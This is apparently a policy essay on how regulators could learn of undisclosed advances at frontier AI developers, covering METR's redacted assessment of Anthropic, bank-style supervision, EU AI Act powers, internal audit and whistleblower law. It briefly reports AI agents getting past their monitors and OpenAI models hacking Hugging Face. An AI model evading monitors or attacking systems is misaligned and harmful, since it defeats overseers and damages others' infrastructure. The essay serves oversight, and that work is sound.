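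If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be today. Two people could read the same evidence and disagree about whether AI had doubled the pace if one compared current progress with the past and the other compared it with what Anthropic would be achieving today without AI.

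The findings surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thought they should have expected it, because company insiders had been warning about it publicly and Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. He has a point, but a company's claim is more credible once an outsider has seen the data behind it, and regulators in particular need a better basis for action than insiders' public statements.

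### The evidence that METR couldn't publish

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence but let METR state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. These included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "more than would be ideal".

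This matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Another expert could have reached a different view from the same evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, tried to work out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must be for overall progress to have doubled.

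Cotra starts by describing capability as computing power multiplied by algorithmic improvements. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth, or one unit a year. For total growth to double from two units to four while computing power still contributed one, algorithms would have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between two and three because she is uncertain how much of the speedup comes from AI.

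Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by a given factor requires increasing labor by the square of that factor, so Cotra estimates that labor must increase by a factor of four to nine. She raises this to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first, and each new one takes more work.

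Ten is close to the figure from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, who voted with emoji and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement could be a coincidence. Under Kwa's formula, which has no separate step for algorithms, researchers have to be only 3.5 times as productive for the overall pace to double. The estimates of algorithmic improvement that Anthropic redacted might well have settled whether ten or 3.5 is more accurate.

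### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speedup from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, but expressed less certainty in the private one. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

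That seems right. No one could measure the speedup precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. But two is Anthropic's warning threshold, so readers would naturally take "not yet" to mean that the company was safely below it. The public version did include caveats. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A careful reader would have known that Anthropic was less sure than before, but not that it thought it might already have passed two.

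| Date in 2026 | Statement | Who could read it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Anyone | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic's private risk report | Selected readers, including METR | Just under two, possibly above it |
| Early November | Anthropic's share-sale filing | Anyone | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Anyone | Plausibly past the threshold by mid-July |

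Different baselines may partly explain why Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold while the company told investors that it soon might. In August, according to Benzinga, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. Cotra reads the threshold as requiring double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR's October figures give a speedup of about 2 times compared with the past and about 1.7 times compared with no AI.

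The public wording probably did little harm, since METR also judged the risk to be low. But METR's account of the private version came at least 83 days after the public version. If the risk had been serious, a regulator who had only the public version would have lost that time.

### Who decides what to redact

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have changed several times, and a company's formal power over the text is a poor predictor of how much it will cut.

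| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a report on sabotage risk, October 2025 | Report drafts and extra non-public evidence | To redact its own public report | METR found the redactions justified on balance |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | To veto or redact the review | No redactions |
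| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of data and interviews | To redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | About what the company's own risk staff see | To redact within set categories, with no veto | METR began work in October |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review, which it could have blocked entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that they made only minor changes to wording and methods after the company's feedback and kept all their conclusions. They had seen only one document and called the review relatively lightweight, so it probably contained less that Anthropic needed to protect than the November assessment, for which METR saw far more material and had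 to omit much more.

METR (2025) accepted the redactions to the sabotage report because Anthropic's public reasons supported them and the company had marked them accurately. In November, METR recorded but did not endorse Anthropic's reason, which was that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

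Under the arrangement that began in October, six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories. This arrangement is better than a right to redact anything non-public, but how much is redacted still depends on how broadly Anthropic reads the categories. An independent referee who could see the disputed passages would make the limits more credible.

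### The case for open evidence

In September 2026, six weeks before METR published its redacted assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. This was her own opinion, not METR's.

She begins by questioning the idea of verifying developers' safety claims. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. So she thinks outsiders should spend less effort checking statements and more producing evidence, as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

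Cotra expects published evidence to help companies learn from each other. Researchers already read rivals' reports to see how other companies handle problems such as monitoring, but the reports rarely contain enough detail for readers to copy the methods. Sharing that detail privately is difficult for legal and social reasons, so publication is the main way for good safety practices to spread.

Publication also lets scientists who don't work for AI companies contribute to safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but they gain much less than employees do from faster progress. Cotra thinks standards written with their help would strike a different balance between speed and caution.

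Her last argument is that requiring investigators to show their evidence and methods lets other experts spot weak investigators. If investigators examine a company and report only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did a good job, so the company could choose friendly ones.

Cotra accepts that intellectual property and limited staff time rule out complete openness. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, METR published its investigation with an appendix on methods, but without its prompts or code. She thought a careful reader could still interpret that report about as well as she could. Six weeks later, she read the Anthropic assessment as an outsider and noted that the redactions included METR's reasons for believing AI was now the main cause of the acceleration.

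Anthropic's reason for redacting is strongest against Cotra's argument about companies learning from each other. Publishing how a company monitors its agents can help its rivals become safer, but publishing which parts of its research AI has sped up most can help them speed up their own, which could make the risks worse for everyone. People worried about AI research automation therefore have good reason to want some of this information kept from other developers.

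But Anthropic's reason could justify hiding almost anything useful on this subject. METR was trying to find out what made research faster, so nearly all its best evidence was bound to interest competitors. Anthropic also profits from keeping that information secret, and an outsider can't tell how much of a redaction protects the public and how much protects the company's lead. Cotra's argument about judging the investigators applies most strongly here, because the public can rely on little besides METR's reputation.

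Officials could read the unredacted assessment in confidence without disclosing it to competitors. That would meet Anthropic's stated objection and let someone else review METR's reasoning. It would work only if the officials understood what they were reading, and it wouldn't bring in outside scientists or spread good practice, both of which Cotra also wants. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full assessment. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but was willing to accept them if the investigation couldn't have happened otherwise.

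Each additional person with access adds some risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, then systematically probed its infrastructure in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believed they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. An earlier METR (2026) post on its safeguards described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. A regulator that wanted the same access would need precautions at least as strict.

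### Depending on an invitation

METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free access to models and free tokens. Like any outside group, it still can't run a company's internal models without the company's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 sets of model evaluations since 2023. The only three without company involvement were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download.

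METR acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. This hasn't stopped it from publishing criticism so far. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of the flawed staff survey, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. But other companies may be less tolerant, and readers can't see which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

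METR also disclosed that one member of its November team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Few people have the skills for this work, so such offers are hard to avoid, and a regulator hiring from the same group would face the same problem.

The company also controls the scope of an assessment. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the 11 weeks, though METR got more than it had expected. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on the subject, so neither METR nor the public can know whether the check would have been reassuring.

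Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators could make it harder for the company to favor a friendly one, if their results are comparable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that inconsistent methods make comparison difficult, according to EconoTimes. She added that evaluators can misjudge an agent if they test the model without the software around it.

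Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners don't need the bank's permission to be there. The company aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

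## Standing supervision and inspection

Bank examiners can arrive uninvited because every bank accepts supervision as a condition of doing business. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills similarly proposes making supervision a legal condition of training AI models above some threshold of computing power. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. A *supervisor* is an official who has both and keeps them after any particular inquiry ends.

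A supervisor can use audits, licenses and filings, but can also ask questions nobody planned for, follow up a week later, and decide whether the answer calls for an order, informal advice or nothing. An auditor, by contrast, checks a fixed set of claims at one point in time. A licensing official decides whether a company may go ahead, usually based on an application the company wrote. An official who reads a filed report, such as California's quarterly summaries, learns only what lawmakers thought to ask when they drafted the law.

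Wills expects supervisors to find out about capability gains that developers haven't publicized, and to monitor developers' own use of AI tools. At first they would mostly read, ask questions and spread good safety practices from one company to another. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should give officials this much discretion only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal.

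### How a supervisor would find an undisclosed advance

Suppose a team of supervisors oversees one developer full time, and the developer must notify them before it starts any training run above an agreed size. In January, the developer gives notice of a run that should finish in late February. The supervisors can then plan when to start examining the model, even though nobody knows yet what it will be able to do.

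Supervisors also have read-only access to the dashboards where the company's managers track internal AI use. When staff start using a new model, its code name appears there. Anthropic's staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, so supervisors who checked once a week would have seen its code name by March 3, five weeks before the announcement.

The supervisors then ask for the test results so far, the record of the decision to let staff use the model, and any messages in which someone objected. Existing documents usually reveal more than a report written for the regulator, because the people who wrote them needed them for their own work.

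In interviews, bank supervisors like to ask managers how they got comfortable with a decision, which is harder to prepare for than a form. Officials interviewing staff at an AI developer can also put the same question to a manager, a security engineer and a researcher who uses the model every day, and compare the answers. They can repeat a question later, too. An official who asked about Mythos Preview again in mid-March might have heard about problems that Anthropic didn't know of on February 24.

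Sometimes the figures won't match. For example, the developer might list three internal models whose logs add up to 700 billion tokens in a week, while the dashboard shows 1,000 billion tokens of internal use. The other 300 billion might come from staff using public models, from automated tests, or from a fourth model that isn't on the list. The supervisors can ask the company to account for the difference and then check its explanation against the logs, so they don't have to prove the source themselves.

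Supervision and inspection still depend on what the company records. Financial firms bar staff from discussing work on personal messaging services so that supervisors can read their work messages later, but staff can still talk in person without leaving a record. Supervisors also can't read everything, so they rely on summaries the company prepares, and the company could leave out anything it wanted to hide.

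A new training method would be especially easy for supervisors to miss, because it may not appear on any dashboard until someone trains a large model with it. Supervisors need to know when researchers have confirmed a method that should make the next model much better, though they don't need to know how it works. One view is that they should leave training algorithms alone, since these are among a developer's most valuable secrets and reveal little about safety, but that seems too generous to the developer.

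### Continuous and dedicated teams

Bank supervision varies in how often officials check a company and how many of them are assigned to it. Both are high for the largest banks. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. These companies send in figures daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. Supervisors spend most of their time reading these reports and meeting managers, and they occasionally examine one subject in depth.

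One argument for treating frontier developers the same way is that companies can prepare for predictable inspections. A company that knows exactly what officials will measure and when can improve the measurement without improving anything else. It is harder to prepare for a supervisor who might ask for any document. Big AI companies are also complicated enough that an official who visits once a year would spend much of the visit learning who does what.

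Speed may be the strongest reason for standing supervision. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a formal bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to 12 weeks, and its rigid structure makes it poorly suited to fast-changing conditions. An examination that began on the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview would have finished, at the earliest, on the day the company announced it. Only officials already receiving information could have learned of the model much sooner.

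Dedicated teams are expensive, so they make sense only if accidents would do great harm and there are few companies to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants but only a few frontier developers. Teams of 20 at five developers would cost $40 million a year, assuming $400,000 per person in pay and overheads. CAISI, the federal testing body, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls too small for reliable safety assessments. Bank regulators often charge fees to the banks they supervise, and similar fees to fund these teams would cost each developer $8 million a year.

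People who imagine strict AI regulation often think of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have permanent offices at power plants. These inspectors live near the plant because much of what they check is physical, such as valves, pumps and how control room staff work. Most of what matters at a bank is in records that officials can read from anywhere. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency still stations examiners permanently at large banks, while British regulators tend not to. AI developers are like banks in that an official could read their logs, code and messages remotely. The main exception is direct work on a model's weights, which should happen on the company's premises to avoid creating a second copy that someone could steal.

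Still, stationing supervisors on site may be more useful than this comparison implies. Research presented in Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026) found that on-site examinations and physical proximity made supervisors' ratings more informative, and that examiners added insight missing from public data. METR's researcher also needed several weeks inside Anthropic to learn how easily an agent could get past its monitors.

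Unlike nuclear power and banking, AI has no agreed way to measure risk. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and banks estimate how much they could lose on a bad day. The lack of an AI equivalent strengthens the case for giving supervisors discretion, because nobody knows enough to write good detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends starting with broad principles, closely overseeing how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as officials learn more. But supervisors with discretion still need a standard to work to, and even bank supervisors lack one. Tarullo (2026) points out that Congress has never specified how safe they should make banks, so people can blame them for almost any failure. An AI supervisor could find out that a model exists without such a standard, but would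 need one to decide what to do about it.

### Supervising the company instead of the model

Many of the difficulties in writing a reporting duty come from deciding which versions of a model count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose to avoid these decisions by regulating the company rather than the model. In their illustration, the law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one.

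The developer would disclose at regular intervals whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was "training, storing, or deploying". Between these regular disclosures, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. These requirements would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new way of combining old models. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never intended to release, would clearly be covered.

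Ball and Ramakrishnan compare regulating drugs with regulating banks. What a manufacturer does after making a pill doesn't usually make that pill more dangerous, so it makes sense for regulators to approve each drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank starts to manage itself badly. AI developers seem closer to banks, because a model's danger depends partly on who has access to it, what other models it works with and how well the company guards its secrets.

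They also explain how automating AI research could defeat a rule based on training computation. Suppose a developer uses a regulated model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a powerful successor with so little computation that it falls below the legal threshold. The rule would cover only the older model, while a rule based on the company's spending would cover both.

A developer might try to escape coverage by splitting its research budget among several subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and an attempt would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may eventually spread to companies too small for the law to cover. They have no full answer, but think the largest developers would still need special attention.

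Company-wide duties remove the arguments about what a model is, but a company must still judge which capabilities are "major". If only the company decides, a cautious lawyer can keep almost anything out of a disclosure. This is a good reason to combine these duties with supervision, since a supervisor can ask about the results the lawyer left out.

### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Office already has some of these powers. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents it must keep, along with any other information needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, misleading or incomplete answers, so a provider asked to list all its models could be fined for leaving one out, even if the rest of the list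 was accurate.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the ordinary software interface or other technical means, including the source code. It may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards, which is probably the closest the Act comes to a supervisory meeting.

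These powers are narrower than the ones Wills has in mind. Neither article mentions interviewing employees, attending meetings or watching a dashboard, and the Commission must state a reason for each request. The powers are also new. The power to request information took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 91* page. That was 62 days after the Commission confirmed the access to Mythos it had negotiated with Anthropic.

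It is unsettled whether the EU AI Act's duties reach a model that isn't on the market. A recital treats a model as being on the market once its developer puts a system containing it into service, but makes an exception for a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds a third condition, that the model must not be one with systemic risk. If the Commission is right, the exception doesn't cover frontier models.

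Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, suggests a reading that reconciles the Act's other provisions. Research and testing before anyone uses a model internally would fall outside the Act. Internal use would bring the model under the Act unless the exemption for scientific research applied. On this reading, Mythos Preview would have been exempt during training and covered once staff began using it. Model 2 would be harder to classify, because Anthropic could argue that a model built for its own researchers was a scientific tool, while the Commission could reply that the research was commercial.

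A developer in San Francisco might also keep a new model away from its European staff and argue that the Act doesn't apply, because the Act refers to a company's own use "in the Union". Pistillo considers a counterargument based on a provision that covers systems whose output people use in the Union, but no court has settled the matter.

The Commission can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about models that are already on sale. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must explain in each Model Report how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An official could therefore ask a good deal about AI research automation, and might even learn of an unreleased model, without first proving that the Act covers such a model.

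### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can have all the access they need and still fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after years of supervision by the Federal Reserve. The bank had grown from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It depended on large uninsured deposits and held bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. According to *Key Takeaways* from the Federal Reserve's review of its own work, supervisors noticed much of this but underestimated how serious it was, and did too little to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

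| Date | What supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Identified weak management of interest-rate risk in three examinations, without issuing a formal finding |
| November 2, 2021 | Told the bank that its management of liquidity (ready cash) fell below expectations |
| May 31, 2022 | Found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 17, 2022 | Downgraded the bank's management rating |
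| November 15, 2022 | Issued the first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| December 1, 2022 | Wrote an internal memo naming liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
| March 10, 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement when California closed the bank |

Depositors withdrew over $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, and its managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. At the time, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks (RegReport, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

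Supervisors considered a downgrade in the autumn of 2021 but decided that they lacked enough support for one, partly because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. They kept collecting evidence because, as staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The reviewers called this approach "too deliberative". The bank's growth also moved it into a category with stricter supervision, but the new team started work only after the move and needed months to understand the bank. The *Material Loss Review* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general agreed that supervision hadn't kept pace with the bank's growth.

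Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, who oversee the regional supervisors, also missed the problem. They rated the San Francisco team's oversight of large banks "Strong" for 2022, and Silicon Valley Bank failed ten weeks after that year ended.

The first downgrade came 288 days after the letter about liquidity, and a similar delay would be much worse in AI. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace, the company's models would gain about 23 points on its capability index in that time, nearly three times the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. SB 53 could produce the same late start, because it identifies large developers by their revenue in the previous calendar year. A regulator should assign a team to a fast-growing developer before it crosses the threshold. It should also decide in advance which discoveries require action within days, because supervisors may otherwise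 spend those days debating whether they have enough evidence.

*Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, blames distraction rather than timidity. It says examiners had drifted into giving management advice and neglected the financial risks that make banks fail. The Federal Reserve's list of the 31 warnings gives this some support. Six concerned liquidity and one interest-rate risk, while about half concerned computer systems, data and outside suppliers. An AI supervisor could become distracted in the same way if lawmakers added privacy, copyright and discrimination to its job, so Wills would limit its mandate to the most serious risks.

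One failed bank is a poor sample, because banks that supervisors quietly rescue don't get reviews. *Supervision Matters* found that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, and that stricter supervision leads to earlier closures and lower costs for the deposit insurer, though it also makes credit harder to get. Bank supervisors seem better at finding problems than at acting on them promptly, which is encouraging for a regulator that mainly wants information.

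### Capture, pay and expertise

Wills concedes that supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they watch. Some will hope for a job there, and others will come to share the company's outlook after years of meetings with clever, friendly people. The risk is greater than in ordinary regulation because supervisors have more discretion and do much of their work in secret, so one who lets a developer off lightly may never have to explain why.

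To keep examiners independent, financial regulators can move them to a different company at least every five years, make them wait before joining a company they supervised, have colleagues review their decisions, and appoint someone to argue the other side. The drawback of rotation is that a new team must learn the company from scratch, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. For AI developers, comparing companies is probably a better safeguard. If supervisors ask every developer the same question in the same week, such as how far its best internal model is ahead of its best public one, an evasive answer will stand out, and so will an official who accepted it.

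Pay is a harder problem, because frontier developers can outbid any government for the few people with the right skills. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract some of them, and they probably will, but perhaps not enough to staff several dedicated teams. Lawmakers could exempt a small agency from normal government pay scales. The agency would also need fewer machine learning experts than one might think, because accountants and data analysts can match logs to a list of models.

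Another proposal is to have AI companies fund their own supervisor. FINRA, a private body that American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, polices its members. In April, Thomas (2026) suggested a version for AI, and by the end of July Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had backed similar plans. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* describes a body that could pay market wages and borrow technical staff from the developers. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. The proposal's response to the risk of industry capture is that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and a formal process would at least make that influence visible.

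The body would be a poor place to report an undisclosed advance, even if that is a fair defense of it as a writer of standards. A developer would be giving its most valuable secrets to an organization that its competitors help govern and staff. The developer would want strict limits on what the body could ask, and its competitors would have good reason to agree because they have secrets too. If governments adopt this approach, they should probably keep the power to inspect internal models in a public agency.

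Officials can also be too harsh or arbitrary, but governments that don't supervise AI developers still make discretionary decisions about them, with less information. According to Third Way, the US government effectively suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, using an export-control directive. A standing supervisor might not have led to a better decision, but its staff would have been familiar with the model before the emergency.

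### What a company's own auditors could add

Supervisors will always be outnumbered, so they need help from people inside the companies they oversee. Many large companies have an internal audit department, whose staff check whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Bank supervisors routinely use these departments' findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how AI developers could set one up. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must already make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its risks properly, and internal auditors could do that job.

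Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. Testing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the tests are expensive and their results go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues doubt that auditors could keep up with unreleased models that change constantly. Checks on the surrounding systems need less specialized staff, and their results stay valid longer. Auditors could establish who can use each unreleased model, whether the logs capture all of that use, and whether anyone responds to alerts. These checks would be the most useful to a regulator worried that a company's disclosures are incomplete, because auditors could compare the company's list of models with its storage, logs and computing bills without trade secrets leaving the company.

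An annual audit would be far too slow. Even a "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks, at least as long as Mythos Preview spent in-house. Gomez and colleagues also discuss continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they come in and people investigate anything odd. Such a system is expensive to build, but a developer that already monitors its agents automatically would have part of what it needs.

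Internal auditors have limited independence, since the company pays them and can decide their careers. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixed team, with a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them may see. A regulator could also require the auditors to send it their full reports and to tell it whenever managers refuse them access. It would still have to check the auditors' work. In 2022, supervisors found that Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit department wasn't fully effective, and that its weaknesses included how it chose what to audit.

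## Employees as a source of information

An employee can tell a regulator about an unreleased model without managers' approval or knowledge. Filings, tests and internal audits all go through people whom managers choose or have time to prepare. Employee reports therefore depend less on the company's willingness to disclose than any other source does, and they have a good chance of exposing a model that someone left off a list of the developer's models. But officials can't schedule these reports, because an employee first has to decide that speaking up is worth the risk.

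### What keeps staff quiet

Many employees don't know much about projects other than their own. A developer can restrict a project to the people working on it, as Anthropic did when it gave only a small testing group access to Claude Mythos Preview for the first 24 hours. A new training method could stay within one team for much longer. Restricting access also makes it riskier for the people who have it to talk. If only 12 people know about a model and an official starts asking about it, managers have only 12 people to suspect, and access logs may narrow the list further.

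Confidentiality agreements discourage staff from speaking up even when a court wouldn't enforce them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a March report by Congress's audit agency, which found that employees stay silent because they don't know such agreements are unenforceable.

Company shares add to the pressure to stay silent. They make up much of the pay at many developers, and staff at a private company often can't sell them until the company arranges a sale. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Foreign employees may also depend on their employer for a visa, and the main federal proposal does not address the threat of losing it, according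 to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

Employees may also fear prosecution, though it is a more remote danger. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter allows up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret, or 15 if the thief knows the theft will benefit a foreign government. The ten-year offense requires an intent to use the secret for someone else's economic benefit, and an engineer who informs a state official for no reward doesn't fit that description well. But an employee deciding whether to contact an official may remember the prison term and overlook the intent requirement.

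### Reports, leaks and resignations

An employee who reports to a regulator can include model names, dates and test results, and the regulator can keep the report confidential and ask follow-up questions. A journalist can alert the public and every regulator at once, but usually has to leave out details that would identify the source. An employee who resigns publicly stakes their name and career on the warning, but loses access to new information and is still bound by any confidentiality agreement. Resignation letters therefore tend to contain more opinion than fact.

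American whistleblower law mainly protects reports to regulators. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's act doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The proposed federal act has the same gap. An employee who goes to the press or publishes company secrets in a resignation letter therefore takes a much larger legal risk than one who tells an official the same thing.

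### California's whistleblower clauses

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", they can tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. The law, as published on FindLaw, forbids developers to punish them for this or use contracts to prevent it, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

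It is unclear which employees are covered. LawAI thinks most safety staff probably are. A broad reading could include anyone in information security, because this part of the law treats the theft of model weights as a critical incident even if it causes only a loss of property. An engineer who trains models and has no safety duties may not be covered.

An older section of California's labor code protects every employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency. SB 53 added legal requirements that extend what employees can report under this protection, such as a misleading claim about catastrophic risk or a large developer's failure to carry out an assessment it promised in its framework. But these protections don't cover contractors or the staff of outside evaluators. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's clauses, according to a California Assembly analysis.

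Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and show the reports and responses to their officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press notes an exception for any officer or director accused in a report. LawAI warns that companies could often work out who wrote an anonymous report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

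The state might share employees' reports more widely than the company's own filings. According to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Attorney General may send covered employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. CAISI's experts could therefore receive an engineer's account of an internal model, although it is uncertain whether they could receive the developer's quarterly summary of the risks. However, LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law.

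The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent, because the employee can win damages and the law shifts the burden of proof toward the employer. But the employer's motive is still hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

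### The EU's directive and reporting channel

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The directive is broader than California's SB 53. It applies to contractors, former staff and job applicants. It also protects relatives, whom SB 53 leaves out. LawAI considers that omission serious because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive also protects people who go to the press if officials fail to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

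The AI Office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions anonymously. However, how far the Act applies to models that stay in-house is unsettled. An engineer dismissed in California for using the channel would also have trouble challenging the dismissal under a European directive.

### The federal bill

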